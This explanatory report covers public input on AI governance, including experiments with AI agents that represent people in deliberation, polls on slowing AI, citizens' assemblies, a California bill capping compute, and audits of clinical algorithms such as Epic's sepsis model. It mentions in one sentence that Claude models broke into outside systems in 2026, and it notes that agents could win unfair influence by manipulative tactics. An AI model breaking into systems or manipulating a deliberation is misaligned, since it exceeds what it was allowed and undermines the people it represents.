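Complaints also have an advantage over surveys, because people describe something that has happened to them and don't have to imagine how a product might go wrong. But complaints arrive only after some people have been exposed to the harm. That delay is tolerable when the harm is a chatbot flattering its users, but it makes complaints useless for preventing a catastrophe.

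### Could AI agents stand in for the public?

All these exercises are slow or shallow because people have limited time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this. An AI agent interviews each person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI system drafts the policy. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind.

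In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. On the subject of privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Participants rated their satisfaction with each method out of 10:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
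| An AI agent represents the person in the discussion | 6.9 |
| One AI system interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

The paper's main finding is that the stand-ins closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the worst and best methods, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches only one of the paper's three satisfaction measures. The same calculation gives about 58% for people's direct comparison of the methods and 40% for the ratings they gave during the discussions.

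None of the three methods had people talk to one another. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how using agents to represent them would compare with a discussion among humans, and opinion split evenly. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part themselves, by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. If deliberation is partly meant to let people reconsider their views, having an agent take their place loses some of that benefit.

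In a larger experiment, agents held nearly 6,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Speaking later also helped, as did running on Anthropic's Claude rather than one of the four other models tested. Someone who knew this could gain more than a fair share of influence. In the human experiment, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

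In an earlier test, agents drafted open-ended rules instead of budgets, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Real people with different interests would probably have disagreed.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents representing the public could one day discuss confidential information that a company could not show the public. This would help because companies redact much of the evidence about their most dangerous models. But the people represented could not see that information or judge how well their agents had argued. The company under discussion might also have built the agents. In the human experiment, a Google model both represented participants and drafted the policy. The experiment measured whether people liked the process, and its budget task was too simple to show whether the resulting policies were any better.

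### How much power did the public get?

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at L1 on their scale, where the public informs a decision that the company makes alone. OpenAI's survey belongs there too, since its staff chose which proposals to accept. Anthropic could have reached L2 by setting rules in advance for merging, rewording, and accepting or rejecting the public's statements. It could have reached L3 by making a binding promise to adopt the result.

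Companies can choose to give up this kind of control. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's social networks, and Meta has to follow its rulings on individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues rate those rulings at L4, though the board does not represent the public. They rate its broader policy advice, which Meta can ignore, at L1.

An older study, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), helps to explain why companies stop at consultation. Researchers interviewed nine people working in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. They found that participation was expensive, that scattered teams handled it separately, and that companies had no incentive to be open about using it. Participants got no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. The interviews ended in January 2023, before the exercises described here. But many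 of the interviewees had shown an interest in participation, so they had no obvious reason to belittle it.

Groves and colleagues also draw on work by Sloane and colleagues, who divide participation into work, consultation and justice. People who label data for a company participate through work, but they have no more say in its plans than any other workers. Critics use the term "participation washing" for exercises that use participation to look good without sharing power.

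It is debatable whether that description fits Anthropic and OpenAI. Both published the data they collected, and OpenAI admitted that it had rejected some proposals, which a company interested only in appearances might have kept quiet. It would be stronger evidence if either company had adopted something it had resisted, but one clause in a constitution and a clarification about political content do not look like difficult concessions.

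Giving the public more power would not automatically have made AI models safer. If OpenAI's survey had been binding, the company might have had to allow the tailored political content it considered dangerous. Before their answers became binding, participants would have needed more time and information, including evidence about a rule's effects across millions of conversations.

### The questions companies kept for themselves

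Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked people how a model or product should behave once it exists. They did not ask the public to decide whether to train a more powerful model, how fast to proceed or what should make them stop. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a democratic process could plausibly make decisions such as which safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

Companies could object that these decisions depend on trade secrets and cannot wait for a public forum. Secrecy need not rule out public input, since METR's staff already read confidential material under agreed terms, and a small panel of citizens could in principle do the same. Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a company that let the public halt its work while its rivals carried on could fall behind. It therefore has a strong reason to offer the public a say only in matters that have little effect on its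 business.

These exercises give modest reason to think that public input can reduce societal risk. The public's constitution reduced bias on a standard test without making the model less capable, and users' complaints got a harmful update withdrawn within about a week. The bias result comes from a single experiment and a type of test that researchers have criticised, so it may not mean less discrimination in practice. Still, public input costs little compared with training a model, and the people affected have pointed out things that developers missed.

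No comparable evidence shows that public input reduces catastrophic risk. Public input can improve the description of what a model should do, but it cannot make the model follow that description. Claude models broke into outside systems in 2026, but not because Anthropic had chosen the wrong values for them, and a constitution written by a thousand citizens would probably have failed in the same way. The public could do more about catastrophic risk by deciding when a company must stop, but no company has yet offered to let the public decide this.

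## Can citizens and legislatures restrain dangerous technology?

No company has let the public decide when it must stop, but in 2026 people inside the industry began asking for it to slow down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to back an international slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive joined them, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

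Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

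The calls met two kinds of resistance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning. A general slowdown might well protect its lead. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Most Americans want AI to slow down, but not urgently

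Five national polls in 2026 found majorities worried about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of each.

| Poll | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
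| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and a point at which to start again, which probably explains much of the gap. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% wanted a pause in both AI development and data centre construction. Some respondents may have agreed only because they disliked having a data centre nearby.

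These polls also show little about how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom thought AI was moving too fast. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. The survey's sponsor, a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who favours AI regulation, had no reason to want that result. A legislator who fights the industry on behalf of these voters may win few votes by doing so.

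### Is the race a stag hunt?

Political theorist Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, use a parable from Rousseau to explain why nobody slows AI development even if company leaders, their staff and most of the public want to. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, the stag escapes. The hunters all prefer the stag and settle for a hare only when they doubt that the others will stay.

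Landemore and Tang see two stag hunts, one between American companies and another between the United States and China. The stag stands for frontier AI progress slow enough for people to make it safe, and the hare stands for a temporary lead. They contrast the stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does.

Invented payoffs make the difference clear. Each figure is what one side gains, depending on what its rival does:

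| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, if a lead is worth less than shared safety | 7 | 4 |
| Race, if a lead is worth more than shared safety | 12 | 4 |

If a lead is worth 7, the race is a stag hunt, and each side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to do the same. If a lead is worth 12, each side should race even if it is certain its rival will hold back.

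Cooperating in a stag hunt is also harder with more hunters. Suppose a company has four rivals, and a single defector ruins the slowdown for everyone. If the company thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 66%, which is enough to justify holding back too. At 85% each, the chance falls to 52%, and the company should race.

We cannot tell from company leaders' public statements which game they are in, because in both games every player wants its rivals to hold back and so has a reason to call for a slowdown. Altman endorsed pacing in September, but Austin quotes a later interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Trump's remark fits the prisoner's dilemma better, since someone who thinks the winner takes everything will value a lead above shared safety.

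Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on how dangerous each side thinks it is. Suppose a lead is worth 14 if all goes well and nothing after a disaster. A government that puts the chance of disaster at one in two values the lead at 7 and is in a stag hunt, while one that puts it at one in seven values the lead at 12 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at about 29%, and few officials in Washington or Beijing have suggested a figure that high. With other payoffs, a much smaller risk would make the race a stag hunt, but Landemore and Tang's premise concerns what governments believe, and they offer little evidence for it in either capital.

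### A witness both sides could believe

Landemore and Tang argue that hunters need assurance rather than coercion. They think assurance about AI requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could report whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace. But Landemore and Tang object that the companies engage these evaluators and set the thresholds they use, so their reports would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

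Assurance works only if the race is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a trustworthy report that a rival is holding back does not remove the temptation to race. Penalties could remove it: if an enforceable agreement cut any racer's payoff by 3, a lead worth 12 would be worth only 9, and assurance would be enough again. Some of the formal race models show that rivals who can retaliate over several years may also restrain one another without a penalty.

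An assembly would also depend on evaluators for its facts, since people chosen by lot cannot inspect training records. It would be better placed to decide what counts as too fast, because that is partly a judgement about acceptable risk. Its independence is harder to guarantee, because members living under an authoritarian government might not feel free to criticise that government, and the US government could dismiss the assembly's findings for that reason.

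There is little sign that governments would listen. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a global assembly that was already being set up, but its first subject was climate change. Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that wants to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies in September 2026, and neither the coalition nor the global assembly can compel governments to act.

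Landemore also doubts the timetable. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she says a global process with meetings in many countries would be the right move if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests a faster route, in which AI companies use their own models to question hundreds of millions of people. That would give up the independence from companies that was supposed to make the assembly credible.

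### The city that paused its laboratories

National and local governments have used citizens' panels for decades, including one on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some biologists, including some of the technique's inventors, feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. After angry public hearings that summer, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments.

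The city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer, but nobody who worked on recombinant DNA. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research proceed under federal safety rules, with some extra precautions. The council enacted these recommendations in February and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

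The elected council made the decision, but it followed the residents' advice closely, and its ordinance bound two powerful universities. It is less clear whether the ordinance reduced risk, and it may have prevented very little. No known outbreak followed, but cities without such a law had none either, and scientists later concluded that the danger was much smaller than they had feared.

It also seems to have done little lasting damage to research, since Cambridge became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Some work did go elsewhere. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, which could do work at the containment level that Cambridge had banned. Regulators cannot count on displaced work moving to a more secure laboratory, as it did in this case.

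The pause may be the most useful feature of this case for AI. It let the council learn the science before acting, without letting the experiments run in the meantime. It also gave the universities a reason to help the board reach an answer, because they had to wait for one.

### Two assemblies and their governments

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows that a randomly chosen group's advice can lead to major legal change when a binding vote follows. From November 2016 to April 2017, 99 citizens and a judge who chaired them considered the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. They recommended much wider access than most politicians had expected. Parliament put the ban to a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal it, and a new law allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

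Irish voters and parliament made the final decision on abortion, not the citizens' assembly. The new law spared many women a trip abroad, as the number who gave Irish addresses at abortion clinics in England and Wales fell from 2,879 in 2018 to 375 in 2019. The case is good evidence that deliberation can help end a political deadlock. But because the assembly recommended loosening a restriction, the case provides almost no evidence that deliberation makes people more cautious about a technology.

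The French climate convention asked for restraint. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their work "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact it directly by regulation.

Macron then rejected three proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened many others before the climate law passed in July 2021. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an advocate's essay, puts the share of proposals now in policy at more than 60%, while the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10% as adopted unchanged. The two figures are compatible if most proposals survived in a diluted form. Members of the convention gave the government's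 response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

The French law probably reduced emissions somewhat, though France's official climate advisers warned that the bill would have a limited effect. Nobody can separate the law's effect from those of the pandemic, energy prices and other policies. Irish voters could accept or reject the main change directly in a referendum, whereas the French promise depended on a president who could reinterpret it. In France, proposals that cost powerful groups money were also easy to drop.

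An assembly that disbands also cannot defend its work. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on random selection and deliberation and argues that scholars should study lasting democratic publics instead. The French experience supports this, because a trade union or environmental group can spend years resisting changes to a bill, which is much harder for 150 people whose assembly has disbanded.

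### A brake that cost lives

Germany's exit from nuclear power shows that a democracy can completely stop using a technology, though doing so may cause more deaths than it prevents. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government quickly shut Germany's oldest reactors, although it had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months earlier. It also appointed a 17-member ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Parliament agreed in June by 513 votes to 79, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

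In a 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to model how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The phase-out cost far more than it saved through fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, even by the largest estimates of those savings they considered.

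The figure is a model estimate, and nobody can identify the individuals who died. Germany might also have prevented many of these deaths by closing coal plants before nuclear ones, so the order of closures is partly to blame. Still, the nuclear phase-out was thoroughly democratic. A broad movement had campaigned for it for decades, and elected representatives approved it overwhelmingly. It reduced the risk of a German reactor accident but probably increased the total risk to life.

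Slowing AI could do similar hidden harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a year's delay. But even a terrible reactor accident would not have ended Germany, whereas the people who want to slow AI fear irreversible losses.

### Who listened to the public about AI?

Citizens' assemblies on AI have so far dealt with smaller questions. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which a research team ran by videoconference. Over eight days, 40 people from 21 states discussed AI systems that use health records, images of faces, browsing history and administrative data. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to determine who is accountable when AI causes harm. Zhang mentions no policy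 that changed as a result, and no public body had committed to respond.

In 2026, 40 randomly chosen residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met as an assembly over three weekends to advise the county government on how it should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they spent more than 1,000 hours on it, about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can carry out such recommendations without anyone else's permission, but it has no power over how fast OpenAI trains its next model.

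Governments more often ask for written comments, which are cheaper and easier to ignore. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined consultations on AI policy in three countries:

| Country | Comments | How the government asked | What it did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 326 | 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions | Said it had listened but did not show how comments shaped its report |
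| Australia | 510 | Two months, with round tables and an online town hall | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group |
| Colombia | 73 | Just over a week, through an online form | Published the final text six days later, with its structure and content intact |

Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which matched specific concerns to specific measures. Few respondents were typical citizens. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the comments, and only one came from someone classed as an individual.

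Paying more attention to public comments would not necessarily have made policy more cautious. In the American consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download, anonymous commenters strongly favoured openness. The government's July 2024 report recommended monitoring these models without restricting them, which is largely what those commenters wanted, whether or not their comments influenced the report.

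### California's pacing bill

On 7 December 2026, California legislators proposed a brake with legal force. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make frontier developers report every month on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could then do three things:

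- limit the computing power that a company devotes to frontier research and development;
- delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research;
- require a company to spend a minimum share of its computing power on reducing risk.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving developers and that a disaster agency would adjust the caps every quarter. Legislators would therefore create the caps, but the agency's officials would decide how strict to make them. It would be hard for a disaster agency to understand such a fast-changing field well enough to revise the limits that often.

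The main technical worry is that a cap set as a share of a company's computing power lets research grow as the company buys more chips. Mowshowitz notes that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has mixed feelings about the bill for this reason. A company that may use 30% of its million chips for research could buy another million and double its research without breaking the cap. It could also relabel some research as customer service or safety work, so the independent checks would be essential. Officials could respond by lowering the percentage, and Mowshowitz thinks the bill may also allow absolute limits on speed and capability.

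Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is so close that this risk has to be accepted. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor, and staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill in a personal capacity. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that also includes SB 11, a separate bill that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

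If SB 27 became law, it would give American companies much of the assurance about one another that Landemore and Tang want. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the bill's launch that companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind". A binding limit on all the leading companies at once would reduce that fear, and it would work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the penalties were large enough. SB 27 would not directly affect the race with China.

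Courts may also restrain companies without a new law. White reports that Bonta has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that it failed to properly secure and monitor its models during testing. A lawsuit like this can punish carelessness and make other companies more careful, but only after something has gone wrong.

### Is a slow and leaky brake worth having?

Democratic decisions take time. Cambridge took about seven months from its first hearing to its ordinance, Ireland took 18 months from the assembly's first discussion of abortion to the referendum, and France took about 21 months from the convention's first meeting to the final vote on its climate law. Germany's parliament took less than four months, but it had already debated nuclear power for decades and a nuclear disaster had just occurred.

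SB 27 looks slow compared with AI development. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and ordinary California laws take effect the following January, so the bill might not bind anyone until 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators pass it as an urgent measure. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation sponsors the bill, thinks full self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests reducing delay by having an assembly set limits in advance within which officials may act quickly, and having a later assembly review whether they kept to them. Another remedy is to pause the most dangerous work first, as Cambridge did.

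Lobbying gives companies a second chance to weaken whatever the public or its representatives decide. SB 53 lost provisions this way in 2025. Gold describes Bores as a top target of the AI industry during Bores's failed bid for Congress, and other politicians will have noticed. But the industry is less united than it was. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has called on governments to define a safe frontier in law in 2027. A company that has publicly asked for limits will find it more awkward to oppose them, although it could still argue over every detail.

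The most serious objection is that restricting development in one place moves the work to places that are less careful. How much this matters depends on whether the law covers the leading developers, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 5%, with 4 points coming from developers the law covers and 1 point from all others. If the law halves the risk from covered developers, the total falls to 3%, and the risk from the others would have to triple to cancel the gain. If each group began with 2.5 points, the risk from the others would only have to rise by half.

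American developers are ahead for now, which favours acting while a law can still cover most of the danger. But the United States has several frontier developers and a federal government that could override California, and China has strong models of its own. Restrictions that lasted for years would probably become less effective as other developers caught up, unless their governments imposed similar ones.

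It would help if restrictions on AI were easy to lift. German utilities began dismantling reactors after they closed, so a later government could not simply reverse the decision. Cambridge's ordinance and SB 27's quarterly caps are easier to revise. If AI turns out to be safer than its makers fear, officials could raise the caps within months, though some research would have been delayed. If officials never had the power to impose caps and AI proved dangerous, they might not get another chance to prevent the harm.

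## What does the evidence from health care show?

Hospitals record what an algorithm predicted and what then happened to the patient, so outsiders with access to both records can check whether the algorithm works. Researchers have done this with two widely used American products and found serious faults in both.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic, whose software holds patient records at more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it.

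*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. The model caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group an alarm was most likely to help.

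The researchers also calculated the chance that the model would give a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides defined sepsis differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected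 sepsis, which would not help the doctor. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Epic had disclosed its accuracy figure to hospitals in an information sheet. The figure was correct by Epic's definition, but it did not show how often the model's alerts would give hospitals information they didn't already have.

Epic released a revised model in November 2022. It predicts a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

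| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row assumes that each hospital sets the alarm to catch 60% of cases. Epic's own figures for the revised model, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the outside testers' results. Epic may have had other reasons to rebuild the model, but it fixed the weaknesses its critics identified, which is good evidence that outside testing improved the product.

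This case is weaker evidence that patients became safer. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how good the predictions were, not how many people survived. They also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model. Its ranking scores in outside tests have ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, so it may work tolerably well for some of them, but a hospital can find out only by testing it on its own patients.

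### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems use algorithms to choose which patients get extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one with data on 49,618 patients at an academic hospital, including 6,079 Black patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

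The bias arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race as an input, but Black patients in the United States have more trouble getting care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, and the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000 (both figures are invented). An algorithm trained on costs will rate the first person as needing more help.

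A developer that checked only the accuracy of the algorithm's cost predictions would have missed the bias, because the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with separate evidence of illness. They calculated that removing it would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

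The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had nearly 49,000 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the algorithm predicted a mixture of illness and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell to under 8,000, a reduction of 84%. This test shows that the developer could remove most of the bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. But it used past records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received help.

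Regulators noticed too. Within days of publication, New York officials wrote to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, demanding that the company stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into how hospitals use such tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) reports in a letter to the federal government that many hospitals had simply accepted their vendors' word that the tools were unbiased.

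### Thirty-one facts about every algorithm

Researchers looked for faults in both the sepsis model and the extra-care algorithm. In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies health record software, completed a rule intended to make information about clinical algorithms routinely available. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

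Since January 2025, a rule has required developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often called a model card. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The rule made this information available to hospitals and their staff but did not require developers to publish it.

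A model card alone would probably not have exposed either fault. Epic could have reported its figures of 0.76 to 0.83 in good faith. A card for the extra-care algorithm might have stated that it predicted costs, which would have given an alert reader a clue, but predicting costs was normal in the industry. A card is more useful as a starting point for a hospital's own tests, because it records the developer's claims.

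ONC proposed to drop the requirement in December 2025 and finalised the change on 26 October 2026. From 28 December, developers will no longer have to supply the 31 facts or apply risk management to their predictive tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC scaled back its wider plan, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still dropped the model cards, although a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed this.

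### Does anyone read the cards?

ONC's strongest argument was that hardly anyone used the information. It wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever looked at one of the 31 facts. It also argued that the rule burdened developers of certified software but did not apply to technology companies selling similar tools without certification.

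The requirement was less than a year old when ONC wrote this, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened a model card, so the absence of evidence of use is not very informative. But ONC's critics have not produced much evidence of use either. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. It also says that 36 health systems had tried out the coalition's own model cards. This shows that organisations want the information, but it doesn't show that anyone has made a safer decision because of it.

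Nonalgorithmic argues that the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that buy AI tools and check their safety, not for clinicians. This is plausible. Workers struggled to understand similar safety sheets about hazardous chemicals, but some employers used them to choose safer products. A doctor also sees alarms one patient at a time, which makes it hard to notice that seven in eight are false.

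An experiment gives another reason to doubt that information at the bedside is enough. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With added images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The images often made the bias visible, but most clinicians apparently did not recognise it. The images explained single predictions and were not model cards, but they were supposed to help clinicians catch a faulty model.

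Hospitals do not always test the predictive models they use. Nong and colleagues (2025), writing in Health Affairs, analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Once the federal disclosure requirement ends, a hospital can still demand the same information in its purchase contract. A large hospital group will find this easier than a small rural hospital with no AI specialists and little bargaining power.

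Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, is running a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. It pays the vendors partly out of the savings from denied requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and released a second batch in October 2026. These showed that in the pilot's first three months, officials had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without telling the public. The problems included late decisions and apparently wrong denials.

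In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%. So people approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This shows how much patients depended on human review, though it doesn't prove that the AI was wrong each time, since it may only have passed doubtful cases to a human. The public learned these figures because officials had kept records and a court case forced the release of those records.

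### What the public can learn about medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI products that count as medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. It publishes a summary of each one, usually written by the manufacturer. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside this system.

The summaries leave out a great deal. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) graded 1,012 summaries on a 17-point scale, with points for facts such as the source of the training data and the accuracy of the results. The average score was 3.3. After the FDA issued guidelines on good practice in 2021, summaries scored only about 0.9 points higher. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that about 95% of 691 summaries did not report the demographics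 of the patients whose data the manufacturer had used, so a hospital could not tell from those summaries whether the device had worked on people like its own patients.

Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025:

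| Evidence the researchers found | Devices |
|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 |
| A registered trial | 34 |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 |
| A trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 |

The paper's title is a little too strong. The researchers found trials mainly by following links in FDA documents, so their count reflects what someone can find by starting from the public record, and they could have missed trials that took place abroad or after authorisation. Most AI devices also reach the market through a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, so a manufacturer may have no trial to disclose.

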